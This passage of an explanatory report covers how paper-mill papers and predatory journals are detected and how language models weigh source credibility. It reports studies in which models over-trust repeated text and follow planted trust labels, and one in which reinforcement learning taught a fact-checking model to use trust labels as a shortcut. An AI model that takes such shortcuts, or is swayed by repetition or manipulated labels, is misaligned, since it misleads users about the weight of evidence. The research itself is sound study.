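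The retrieval multiplier would be fairly easy to measure. A researcher could take a question that a systematic review has covered and divide the share of positive results among the papers an AI tool retrieves by the share among the studies in the review. If 84% of the retrieved papers and 60% of the reviewed studies were positive, the multiplier would be 1.4. For psychology as a whole, if 92% of published results are positive, the multiplier could be at most about 1.09, even if the tool retrieved only positive results.

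## How paper-mill papers and predatory journals are detected

Most suspected paper-mill papers have no retraction notice, so readers and publishers have to look for other signs of fabrication. Mills work fast and reuse material, which leaves traces in the wording, laboratory details, images, author lists and citations. Nearly all of these traces also appear in some honest papers.

### Tortured phrases

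In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) collected dozens of strange substitutes for standard terms in computer-science papers, including "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise" and "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest", a statistical method. They suspected that the phrases came from software that translates, rewrites or generates text. Some authors run copied text through paraphrasing tools so that plagiarism checkers won't detect it.

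In May 2021 they searched Dimensions, a large database of scientific literature, for 30 of these phrases. Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matching papers. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days for the 2018–2020 volumes to 25 days for those of early 2021, and thirty papers had almost identical dates of submission, revision and acceptance. The search had uncovered a problem with the journal's editing that was much larger than a few badly worded papers.

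Cabanac later built the Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that searches 130 million publications every week. Cabanac writes in *Problematic Paper Screener* that it has been instrumental in more than 1,000 retractions. Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and several other publishers use it, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page.

A single odd phrase is weak evidence, since a phrase like "enormous information" can be clumsy but innocent. The Problematic Paper Screener therefore lists a paper only if it has at least five tortured phrases or one obvious one, according to its *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* page. Only 3% of the papers with any match meet this rule. People then read the listed papers, which matters because a paper may have a good reason to contain the phrases. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), a paper about this kind of pollution, quotes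 such phrases as examples, and its author expected the Screener to flag it for them.

The search itself also makes mistakes. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the Screener with a new search program on papers from Hindawi. Among the first 200 results they examined, they counted 48 false positives, which they traced to problems such as the way the database handles special characters. They also counted 52 false negatives, partly because the new program skipped figures, tables and references. These counts measure errors in matching text, not how many of the correctly matched papers are honest.

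A bigger limitation is that the Screener can only find phrases that someone has already reported. The list had 6,545 phrases in February 2025, only 42 of them from the humanities and social sciences, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025). Searching for tortured phrases also can't detect a fabricated paper written in normal English.

### Gene sequences, cell lines and images

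Genetics papers often print the short DNA or RNA sequences used to detect a gene or switch it off. Anyone can compare these sequences with a public database of known genes. If a sequence matches a different gene from the one the paper names, the experiment can't have worked as described. The Screener includes a detector for such errors, called Seek&Blastn, and another for problematic cell lines, the laboratory-grown cells used in many cancer experiments. Some papers name cell lines that nobody can trace, and others use lines that scientists have shown to be misidentified.

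Errors in sequences and cell lines, unlike odd wording, don't depend on how good the authors' English is. But honest researchers also make these errors, as Scancar and colleagues acknowledge, and checking for them doesn't help with a paper that reports no sequences or cell lines.

Reused images can link papers that otherwise seem unrelated. If two unrelated teams publish the same photograph of cells as the result of different experiments, at least one of the papers is suspect. Volunteers look for such duplicates and post them on PubPeer, and some keep lists of suspected mill papers. Image manipulation also happens outside mills, so an altered image may be the work of one dishonest scientist. AI image generators could make this check less useful, because a mill that makes a new picture for every paper leaves no duplicates.

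### Adverts, authors and citations

Some mills advertise openly. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Pirelli (2026) collected offers for more than 4,000 paper titles or topics from over 200 social media channels and looked for matching papers in IEEE conference proceedings. Pirelli found 2,062 matching papers in 366 proceedings, and at one conference they made up 23.51% of all papers. An advert for a paper's title is much more direct evidence of a sale than anything in the paper's text, although it doesn't show which authors paid.

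The matched papers also had features that could help identify others. Their authors came from an unusually wide range of institutions, six-author papers were especially common, and there were signs of citation manipulation. A shared affiliation can also help identify suspect papers. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports on an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author from the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network", a suspected mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited these papers.

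A paper can look suspicious when it has many citations but few readers. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 33,000 articles from cancer journals that found thousands like this. Real research can also have a large international team or an odd citation pattern, so these signs are more useful for finding clusters of papers than for judging a single one.

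Researchers can't rely on retraction notices to identify sold authorship. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student in Tallinn, compiled nearly 15,000 records of retractions in computer science, and fewer than 2% involved direct misconduct over authorship. According to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026), Sokolov says the figure is low because private sales leave no clear trace and publishers record only what they can prove. A program trained on the reasons stated for retractions would therefore have few examples of sold authorship.

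### A text classifier for cancer papers

In a January 2026 *BMJ* study, Scancar and colleagues tested whether a program could recognise mill papers from their titles and abstracts, which are much easier to obtain than full papers. They expected the mills' templates to leave the same patterns in many papers.

The team used 2,202 retracted cancer papers listed in the Retraction Watch Database as paper-mill products, and 2,202 presumably genuine papers as controls. The team didn't choose the controls at random, because any undetected mill papers among them would have trained the program to treat mill papers as genuine. About a third came from four leading journals (*Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*). Another third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no mill retractions in the database.

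Most of the retracted papers were from China, so the program might simply have learned to recognise how Chinese researchers write English. To reduce that risk, the team included among the controls 600 highly cited papers from Taiwan and 101 papers from Chinese institutions in the four leading journals. They also checked every control for complaints on PubPeer.

The program is a version of BERT, a small language model suited to classifying text. BERT can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the team split each title and abstract into sentences and labelled every sentence according to the paper it came from. For a new paper, the program estimates the probability that each sentence comes from a mill paper, then averages those probabilities to score the paper. One strange sentence therefore has little effect unless the rest of the abstract is similar. The team set the threshold for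 flagging a paper to keep false alarms low.

The model classified 502 of 551 held-out papers correctly, an accuracy of 0.91. In a second test, on 3,094 papers from the image experts' lists and 3,100 new controls, its accuracy was 0.93. The model also flagged 72% of 873 papers that earlier studies had flagged for problems with gene sequences or cell lines, although it had no information about those problems. This is fairly good evidence that the model detects more than the habits of a few mills, unless it was responding to something else the papers had in common, such as their country of origin.

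The team then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them (9.87%). The share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. It was highest for stomach cancer, at 22%, and below 2% for epidemiology. Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the model flagged more than 10% of the papers from 2022.

The choice of controls makes these figures hard to interpret. A typical cancer paper doesn't come from *Cell* or from Norway. Honest but routine work may resemble mill papers more than it resembles the controls, and the tests can't show whether this is so because their controls came from similar sources. The second test may have been especially easy because the team did not add a special group of Taiwanese papers to its controls.

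Country of origin is the most sensitive issue. The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from China and 2% of those from the United States. Scancar and colleagues take some reassurance from the mill papers that the model missed, because 90% had Chinese first authors, compared with 47% of all validation papers. But half of the validation papers were controls, presumably with few Chinese authors. If so, about 90% of all the mill papers had Chinese first authors, the same share as among the missed ones. That comparison doesn't show how often the model wrongly flags genuine Chinese papers. The team suggests building a large set of ordinary Chinese papers, verified by hand, which would allow a fairer check.

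### How many of the flags are right

The proportion of flagged papers that come from mills depends largely on the prevalence of mill papers, meaning their true share of the literature, so an accuracy of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of flagged papers come from mills. Prevalence matters in the same way for models' false reports of retractions.

In the first test, the model caught 87% of mill papers (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 96% of controls (its specificity). If it screened 10,000 cancer papers and 3% of them came from mills, the estimate for biology and medicine as a whole, it would flag about 260 of the 300 mill papers and about 423 of the 9,700 genuine ones. Only 38% of its flags would be right. With the second test's specificity of 99%, it would wrongly flag about 84 genuine papers, and 76% of its flags would be right.

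The calculation can also run backwards, from the share of papers flagged to the prevalence. The flagged share consists of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for a flagged share of 9.87% gives the last row of the table, which uses the exact counts from each test.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
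| Sensitivity | 86.6% (239 of 276) | 87.2% (2,698 of 3,094) |
| Specificity | 95.6% (263 of 275) | 99.1% (3,073 of 3,100) |
| Correct flags if prevalence is 3% | 38% | 76% |
| Correct flags if prevalence is 10% | 69% | 92% |
| Prevalence implied by the 9.87% flagged | 6.7% | 10.4% |

Assuming a prevalence of 10%, Scancar and colleagues themselves estimate that about 70% of flagged papers are mill papers, which matches the first test. At that rate, about 78,000 papers would be wrongly flagged.

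If 3% of the screened papers came from mills, the model would have flagged 6.8% of all the papers at the first test's error rates or 3.5% at the second's, but it flagged 9.87%. Either mill papers are more common in cancer research than in medicine generally, which Scancar and colleagues think likely, or the model wrongly flags ordinary papers more often than it did the controls. If the true figure is 3%, mill papers make up at most about 30% of the flagged papers, even if the model caught every one.

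The older papers give a rough check on the false-alarm rate. Paper mills were probably rare around 2000, yet the model flagged about 1% of papers from those years, which suggests a rate near 1%, in line with the second test. But cancer research has changed a lot since then, so the model may make more mistakes on recent papers. A prevalence of 7–10% is a reasonable estimate from the study only if the controls represent honest papers well, which nobody has shown.

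### Language models as detectors

A larger language model can give a reason for its prediction as well as a score. In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 10,000 biomedical papers, about a quarter of which had been retracted. The model predicts whether a paper is at risk of retraction for any reason, so it doesn't specifically detect mill papers.

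The model gets the paper's title and abstract, along with reputation information including each author's h-index (a measure based on how many well-cited papers someone has written), the average citation count of papers from the author's institution, and the journal's rank. The team converted these measures into labels from "very low" to "very high" because language models handle words better than raw numbers.

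Chen and colleagues found that the reputation labels raised Pub-Guard-LLM's average F1 score from 66.5% to 76.2%. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of retracted papers found. The best of the simpler classifiers scored 66.9%, so most of Pub-Guard-LLM's advantage seems to come from knowing who wrote the paper and where it appeared.

This also makes the system unfair. Chen and colleagues compared its verdicts on papers with similar content but different reputations, and detected bias against low-ranked journals in 46.1% of 2,192 test cases. They found no cases of bias against high-ranked ones. They tried several remedies:

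- Giving the model related papers to compare with the one under review cut the bias cases by 81.5%, but the F1 score fell to 49.9%.
- Having two models argue for and against the paper before a third decided cut them by 30.5%, with an F1 score of 73.5%. Bias against low-ranked authors and institutions went up, however.
- Retraining on copies of papers with the reputation labels reversed cut them by 28%, with an F1 score of 69.0%.

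Pub-Guard-LLM's written explanations also call for caution, because they may not describe what led to its verdicts. To create training examples, the team told a larger model which papers journals had retracted and asked it to make "a firm case" against them, so Pub-Guard-LLM learned to argue for a verdict.

Retracted papers are also far rarer in practice than in the test data. Sokolov puts the current rate at about two per 1,000 papers. If Pub-Guard-LLM's F1 score of 68.6% on the general test set came from finding 68.6% of retracted papers and being right in 68.6% of its flags, its false-alarm rate would be about 9%. Among 1,000 ordinary papers, it would flag one or two that journals later retract and about 90 others. Some of those 90 might deserve retraction, but an editor would have to check all the flagged papers to find them.

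*TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) examines tables of results rather than reputation. A language model can easily imitate a table's headings and row labels because it has learned from thousands of similar tables, but inventing numbers that look like real measurements is harder.

TAB-AUDIT uses a second language model to measure the perplexity of each part of a table, which is higher when the text is harder for the model to predict. The system calculates the perplexity of the table's digits alone and of its words with the numbers hidden, then takes the difference. Fabricated papers more often have tables that look conventional but contain digits that are hard to predict. The system adds simpler clues, such as repeated values and columns that rise too neatly, and takes the median across all the tables in a paper.

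Huang and colleagues tested a detector for fabricated papers in the field of language technology. They used 1,012 recent human-written papers and 976 that OpenAI's GPT-4o had fabricated on similar topics. When set to wrongly flag about 5% of the human-written papers, the best version caught 93.3% of the fabricated ones. Three doctoral students who tried to spot fabricated tables by eye did only moderately better than guessing.

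TAB-AUDIT did worse when the fabricated papers came from GPT-5.2, a later model, detecting only 21.8% of them at almost the same false-alarm rate. One version of the system detected 3.0% of the fabricated papers while flagging 5.5% of the human ones, which is worse than flagging papers at random. A mill could presumably evade the detector by switching to a newer model. Huang and colleagues made all the fakes themselves, so their study doesn't show how well TAB-AUDIT would detect real mill papers, some of which may contain tables that people invented or copied.

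Both systems learned from examples of bad papers. Asking a chatbot without that training to find errors is much simpler, but Thelwall found that the answers were nearly useless for screening. He gave three offline models the full text of papers from eight MDPI journals, asked whether the methods contained any "clear errors", and told the models not to mention errors they were unsure about. Gemma 3 still reported clear errors in at least 97% of the papers from each journal. GPT OSS reported them in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal, and DeepSeek R1 in 58% to 86% of its usable answers.

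Some of these errors may be real, since many published papers have faults. Thelwall looked at 30 papers and found some of the claims wrong and others correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. In two papers the claims were plausible but too complex for him to settle. The prompt may have encouraged fault-finding, because it also asked the models to describe the errors and copy out the relevant text.

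Models' answers seem to depend heavily on how the question is worded. Chen and colleagues noticed that general chat models tend to label every paper "not retracted", and Thelwall's models did much the same when he asked about retraction. A model that passes nearly every paper on one question and fails nearly every paper on another can't separate good papers from bad. Thelwall did not ask about errors in the retracted papers in his study, so the models might find more serious errors in them.

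### Classifying journals

Predatory journals have usually been identified through lists made by hand. Some lists warn against journals, such as Beall's List and the one sold by the company Cabells. Others, such as the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), admit journals that meet certain standards. The criteria can be hard to apply. *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals*, which compared the two kinds of journal, reports that it was quite subjective to judge whether the listed editors were real people with a real connection to the journal. The checklists behind warning lists also don't always separate poor journals from deceptive ones, according to *How reliable and useful is Cabell's Blacklist?* (2020).

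Zhuang, Liang and Acuna (2025), in *Estimating the predictability of questionable open-access journals*, tried to automate the detection of such journals. They trained a model on 12,869 journals in the DOAJ and 2,536 that the DOAJ had removed for questionable practices. The model uses a journal's website and publication records, including its editors' affiliations and its authors' average h-index. Acuna told Beadle, in *AI helps spot 1000 questionable journals*, that the team avoided the word "predatory" because it is so loaded, and based its definition of "questionable" on the DOAJ's decisions.

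The team then ran the model on 15,191 journals from Unpaywall, a directory of free research articles. According to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect predatory journals*, the model flagged 1,437 journals. The team concluded that 1,092 of these were questionable and 345 were false positives. The model missed about 1,780 other questionable journals. So about 76% of its flags were correct, but it found only about 38% of the questionable journals.

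These numbers are probably projections. The Scientist's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time* explains that the team estimated the 75% success rate by repeatedly training the model on part of the DOAJ data and testing it on the rest. Only about 2,000 of the Unpaywall journals were in the DOAJ, so the model may do better or worse on the others. Enssib's *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle aider à détecter les revues aux pratiques discutables* points out that users can adjust the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the model then misses more questionable journals.

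The model can sort journals much faster than people can compile a list by hand, including thousands that no committee has time to examine. But the model is not an independent check on the lists, because it was trained on one of them. Other journal classifiers have the same limitation. One described in *Unveiling the Predators* (2026) was trained on 833 links to journals on two warning lists and 1,213 links to journals from approved sources. If a list is unfair to some kinds of journal, a model trained on it will probably be unfair to them too. Using authors' h-indexes could also count against honest journals that publish young researchers or serve poorer countries.

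A journal's standing is also a weak guide to the papers in it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2021) found in *What makes a journal questionable?* that many of the journals on a Chinese government warning list have high impact factors. Avoiding predatory journals won't keep out mill papers published in respected ones.

### Evasion and wrongly flagged authors

Mills can change their methods once they know how their papers are detected. Tortured phrases come from crude rewriting tools, and a mill that uses a modern chatbot to paraphrase copied text should produce few of them. The number of papers flagged by Scancar and colleagues leveled off after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. They suggest that publishers may have fought back successfully, that mills may have used AI to move to new templates, or that PubMed hadn't yet listed all the latest papers. The study doesn't show which explanation is right,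 so the plateau is not good evidence that mills are producing fewer papers.

Programs for detecting AI-written text are a poor way to identify paper-mill papers. Their results are unreliable, and even a correct result wouldn't prove fabrication, because honest scientists write with AI too. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of such detectors on Russian text, found that changing only a text's formatting could reverse the verdict. It concludes that a "machine text" verdict can't justify an accusation.

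Evidence that doesn't depend on writing style should stay useful for longer. A paraphrasing tool won't correct a wrong gene sequence, delete saved screenshots of an old advert, or create a record of past collaboration between co-authors who have never worked together. Mills can adapt to these checks too, but that takes more effort than rewording an abstract.

A false alarm can hurt a researcher, particularly if an editor or employer treats it as proof. The risk is greatest for researchers whose work these systems are more likely to flag, such as those who publish in low-ranked journals. Chen and colleagues write that nobody should use Pub-Guard-LLM to accuse researchers of misconduct, rank them or reject manuscripts automatically. The same caution applies to an AI company that uses such scores to decide which papers its products rely on.

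Three journals from a major publisher are testing the BMJ model on cancer manuscripts. Editors see its result alongside those of other tools, and they reject a paper only after finding serious problems themselves. The journals don't tell authors that the model flagged their paper, and the team has not released the model, because mills could use the flags or the model to adjust their templates. But as a result, an honest author whose manuscript gets extra scrutiny has no chance to explain a false alarm.

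## How models weigh the credibility of sources

Detection programs can at best estimate the probability that a paper came from a mill, so a model that draws on the literature will sometimes have to use papers that may be fabricated. A doubtful paper should count for less than a sound one, and a short calculation shows roughly how much less.

Suppose that a share *f* of the papers about some kind of claim are fabricated, and that fabricated papers always report a positive result. Honest studies detect a real effect with a probability called power, and report an effect that doesn't exist with a probability called α. One positive paper then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by:

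[(1 − f) × power + f] / [(1 − f) × α + f]

The top half is the share of papers that would support the claim if it were true, and the bottom half is the share that would support it if it were false. With a power of 0.8 and an α of 0.05, both common values, the results are:

| Share of papers fabricated | One positive paper multiplies the odds by | A claim that started at 10% rises to |
|---|---|---|
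| 0% | 16 | 64% |
| 3% | 10.3 | 53% |
| 10% | 5.7 | 39% |

A small amount of fabrication does a lot of damage because honest papers rarely support false claims. Only 5% of honest papers on a false claim support it, compared with all of the fabricated ones, so if 10% of the papers are fabricated, they would make up more than two-thirds of those supporting the claim.

The formula also works for a single paper if *f* is the probability that this paper is fabricated. For the cancer-paper classifier that Scancar and colleagues built, the share of correct flags could be 38% or 76%, depending on the error rates. A flagged positive paper would then multiply the odds by only 2.1 or 1.2, respectively. At *f* = 1 the multiplier reaches its minimum of 1, so a paper that is certainly fabricated is evidence neither for nor against its claim.

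Real papers are probably weaker evidence than the table suggests, because journals prefer positive results and some failed studies go unpublished. Several papers are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. If 10% of papers are fabricated, two unrelated positive papers multiply the odds by about 32, but if one mill wrote both from the same template, the second adds almost no evidence.

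Researchers have mostly used invented facts and news outlets, rather than scientific papers, to test how models weigh sources. The results still give some idea of how a model will treat a doubtful study.

### Which sources models prefer

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events, so the models had no prior knowledge of the subjects. The tables in each pair differed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The team measured how likely a model was to choose each version when neither had a source, then attributed the versions to invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed.

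The models were fairly consistent in preferring government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, and most slightly favoured people with academic titles.

Repetition could reverse this order. When the prompt contained a social media user's table twice and a government agency's table once, every model favoured the user's version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points, even though no new source had confirmed the claim. When the team instead named two different users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded to repeated text and hardly at all to a second source, which is roughly the opposite of what the odds calculation requires.

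Copies of papers could plausibly have the same effect. Most of the questionable AI-written papers that Haider and colleagues found on Google Scholar existed in several copies, and a search might return two copies of one such paper alongside one sound study. A product can remove exact duplicates before the model reads them, but copies on different websites often differ slightly.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. They got better results by training a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and adding a prompt about credibility. This reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences.

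Models are much worse at telling apart sources of the same kind. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the share of Americans who held some opinion in a given year. They then told each model that a news outlet had given a certain number and recorded how far the model's answer moved. The outlets were real and had reliability scores that combined several expert ratings.

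Over nearly 670,000 trials, the more reliable outlet moved the answer further in only 51–52% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. An outlet's popularity influenced answers about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were tiny (correlations of 0.07 and 0.03). Larger and newer models were less swayed by false numbers but no better at distinguishing between outlets. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

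These results are compatible with those of Schuster and colleagues, who compared a government agency with a stranger on social media. A research assistant usually has to compare one journal with another, which is closer to comparing two news outlets.

### Knowing which source is better and using it

A model may fail to favour a reliable source because it rates the source inaccurately, or because it rates the source accurately but doesn't use the rating. Ashkinaze and colleagues found both problems. When they asked models to rate each outlet before answering, the ratings had a moderate correlation with the expert scores (0.41) and a correlation of only 0.46 with how far the models then moved their answers. Asking for a rating first made the models more sensitive to the expert scores, but the correlation between those scores and how far the answers moved was still only 0.089.

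Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separated the two problems more cleanly, using 500 invented scenarios and 13 models. In the central test, two sources disagreed about a fact, such as an object's location. Later checks had confirmed seven of one source's last eight reports, but only four of the other's. The team asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report it accepted. They then swapped the two records, changed nothing else and asked again.

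Their measure is the share of answers that side with a given source when it has the better record, minus the share that side with it when it has the worse one. A model that ignores the records scores 0, and a model that always follows the better record scores 100. These are some of the results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of exchanging the records (points) |
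|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All six models almost always identified the source with the better record, but they differed enormously in whether this changed their answer. Zhang and colleagues don't call either answer correct, because the scenario leaves the truth open. But with only two possible answers, a source that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. If the two reports are otherwise equally good, a careful reasoner would follow the source with the better record every time and score 100.

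Models that ignored the records could still be influenced by the order of the reports. Swapping the records moved Qwen3.5-27B by 0.7 points, while changing the order of the reports moved it by 43.7. If this model read two conflicting studies, their position in the search results might matter much more than the journals' records.

The models handled shared evidence better. In another test, the team compared two messages based on one observation with two messages based on separate observations. The difference moved GPT-5.4 by 75 points, Qwen3.5-27B by 58.7 and GPT-6 Sol by 42.3, while repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B by only 2. These models did much better than those in *Whose Facts Win?*, perhaps because the scenarios state where each message came from. Papers from the same mill don't include this information, so a model would first have to work out that they are connected.

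### What added instructions change

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could get a model to use knowledge it already had. They added material to the prompts of three Qwen models in steps, without giving any new evidence.

Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of exchanging the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Organizing the same facts in a ledger made little further difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect by another 39.2 and 47.2 points respectively, to about 65 in both models. In Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, the effect stayed below 1 point whatever the team added. The same wording may not work on other companies' models.

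A research assistant could easily follow this recipe by putting each paper's status next to the passage it quotes and including a rule for using it. But models don't respond consistently to reliability figures. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma and Claude at least changed in the right direction. When the source's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which Gemma followed its wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, and Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%.

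*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice questions with four options, Gemma and Qwen moved towards the advised option even when the advice was right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, or never right, which rules that option out. Advice described as 1% reliable moved them further than advice described as 5% reliable.

Telling a model to ignore a source doesn't fully work either. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise two texts and ignore the untrustworthy one. When it paired Reuters with an unknown source, the unknown source still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are older models, but the result is a reason to keep fabricated papers out of the prompt if the product can identify them.

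### When reliability labels count for too much

Some systems rely on reliability labels more than their designers intend. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, studied models that read several pieces of evidence, each with a label such as "high" or "low" trust, and decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. The researchers swapped the high and low labels without changing the text of the evidence, then compared the answers.

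The labels were meant to affect a model's confidence and its requests for more evidence, but not its verdict. Confidence and requests changed in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But verdicts also changed, in 4–23% of confident cases for the Qwen3 models and in up to 50% for Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model.

Whether this is a fault depends on the kind of change. Most changes were between a definite verdict and "not enough information". Su and colleagues count these as errors because labels can be wrong or out of date, and an attacker might alter them. They accept that another designer could reasonably want a model to withhold a verdict when it has only low-trust evidence. That policy seems better for scientific papers, because a reader usually can't tell invented measurements from real ones from the text alone, so information about the source is part of the evidence.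 By the odds formula, a paper that is probably fabricated provides almost no evidence, even if it is well written.

Reversals between "supports" and "refutes", which made up 13–40% of the changed verdicts in the main test, are harder to defend. If all the evidence for a claim loses credibility, the claim loses its support, but it doesn't become false. A reversal can be reasonable when the evidence is mixed, since a new label may change which side is stronger, and in one of the team's examples the reversal produced the correct verdict. But with one trained model, 74% of the reversals came from sets of evidence with no low-trust source, where the exchange could only lower trust. Some of those sets may also have had medium or unrated sources, which would explain some of these reversals.

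Further training can make a model depend more on the trust labels attached to sources. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised the share of Qwen3-8B's confident verdicts that changed with the label from 10.5% to 15.0%. Accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. The reward was not based on trust, but every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be refuted by the evidence, which may have taught the model to use the label as a shortcut.

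A prompt that stated the intended rule backfired, raising one model's rate of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 20.0%, mostly because it also included advice against committing to a verdict on low-trust evidence alone. Training on each claim with both sets of labels and the same correct verdict worked somewhat better. It reduced changed verdicts by 7–35% in four of six tests on a small model, but had no detectable effect on the larger one.

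### Can a model learn reliability during training?

In the cases so far, the model was given a source's name, record or label. When it answers from memory, it can favour reliable sources only if it learned more from them during training.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that models can learn to give more weight to reliable sources without anyone designing them to. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a model on questions and answers about those people. The training data also included definitions saying who each alias stood for, each beginning with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

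The team then trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, without any questions. All the new definitions were correct, but the model later answered questions better about the aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned to absorb more from the reliable source, which the team calls implicit meta-learning. A tag that had been right only half the time in the earlier training made no difference.

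A journal's name might work like one of these tags. If a journal's papers often conflict with the rest of the corpus, a model might learn less from its later papers. But this requires other documents that contradict the bad ones, and there may be none for a mill paper about a rarely studied gene. Many fabricated papers that agree with each other could even make a source look reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about conspiracy theories that seem consistent.

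The researchers also acknowledge that the effect was small, that they used only toy data and that they can't fully explain it. In one test, the model learned more from definitions with a new tag than from those with the reliable tag.

Later evidence from more realistic documents is discouraging. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on several versions of documents containing false facts. The versions attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable fictional ones, or to nobody, and the models believed the false facts to much the same degree each time. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, but this doesn't help against paper mills, because their articles are full of technical language. A source's name could matter more where documents contradict each other, but there is currently little reason to expect a model to discount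 a predatory journal on its own.

### How PaperQA2 weighs a paper

An AI research assistant can look up facts about each paper and give them to the model. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how PaperQA2, an open-source program from the research organisation FutureHouse, does this. After the search, a language model summarises each of the best passages and scores its relevance to the question, and the program adds information about the paper, such as its journal and citation count. Only the highest-scoring summaries go to the model that writes the answer.

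The program can also add papers that cite the relevant ones or are cited by them, and it can search again if the results are poor.

The current documentation for Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2* lists Crossref and Semantic Scholar among the program's sources of metadata and mentions a check for retractions. In one example, the reference for a chemistry paper ends with "This article has 243 citations and is from a domain leading peer-reviewed journal." By default, the program retrieves ten passages and uses at most five in an answer, so a small change in the passages' scores can determine whether a paper appears in the answer.

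In that example, a language model reads the citation count and journal rank as text. No formula gives them fixed weights, so their effect depends on the model. A model that behaves like Qwen3.8-27B might ignore them, while another might give them more weight than the paper's content. Changing the model could change how PaperQA2 weighs evidence, even if the rest of the program stayed the same.

PaperQA2's test results don't show whether this information helps. On 248 questions about biology papers, 85.2% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 73.8% for human experts. But Skarlinski and colleagues chose questions whose answers ideally appear in only one paper, so the test measures how well a program finds the right passage and doesn't require it to choose between good and bad sources.

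### Is journal prestige a fair guide?

Citation counts and journal ranks measure prestige, and there is a strong case that prestige is a poor and unfair guide to the truth.

Citations show that a paper attracted attention, not that it is reliable. The fraudulent TIGIT paper that ChatGPT recommended had hundreds of citations. Candal-Pedreira (2024) counted 8,479 citations to 416 retracted paper-mill papers, about 20 each, which would look respectable in many fields. Some of these papers cited one another in clusters, so a program that follows citations from one could collect several more. Honest authors also cite predatory journals. According to *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences*, 23 of 127 manuscripts accepted by the *Journal of Human Lactation*, a legitimate journal, cited predatory articles.

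Journal rank may not be a much better guide to credibility. Scancar and colleagues' classifier flagged more than 10% of recent cancer papers even in the top tenth of journals, compared with more than 15% overall. If every flagged paper were fabricated, a positive result in a top journal would multiply the odds that its claim is true by at most 5.7, and one in an average paper by at most 4.3. That difference is far smaller than the gain from a second independent study.

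Like Pub-Guard-LLM, prestige weights are also unfair to good work in low-ranked journals. They are unfair to new papers too, which have few citations whatever their quality. If research assistants favour papers with many citations, people will read and cite those papers more, and the citation gap may widen. Schuster and colleagues think that trust in institutions is generally justified, but point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official view.

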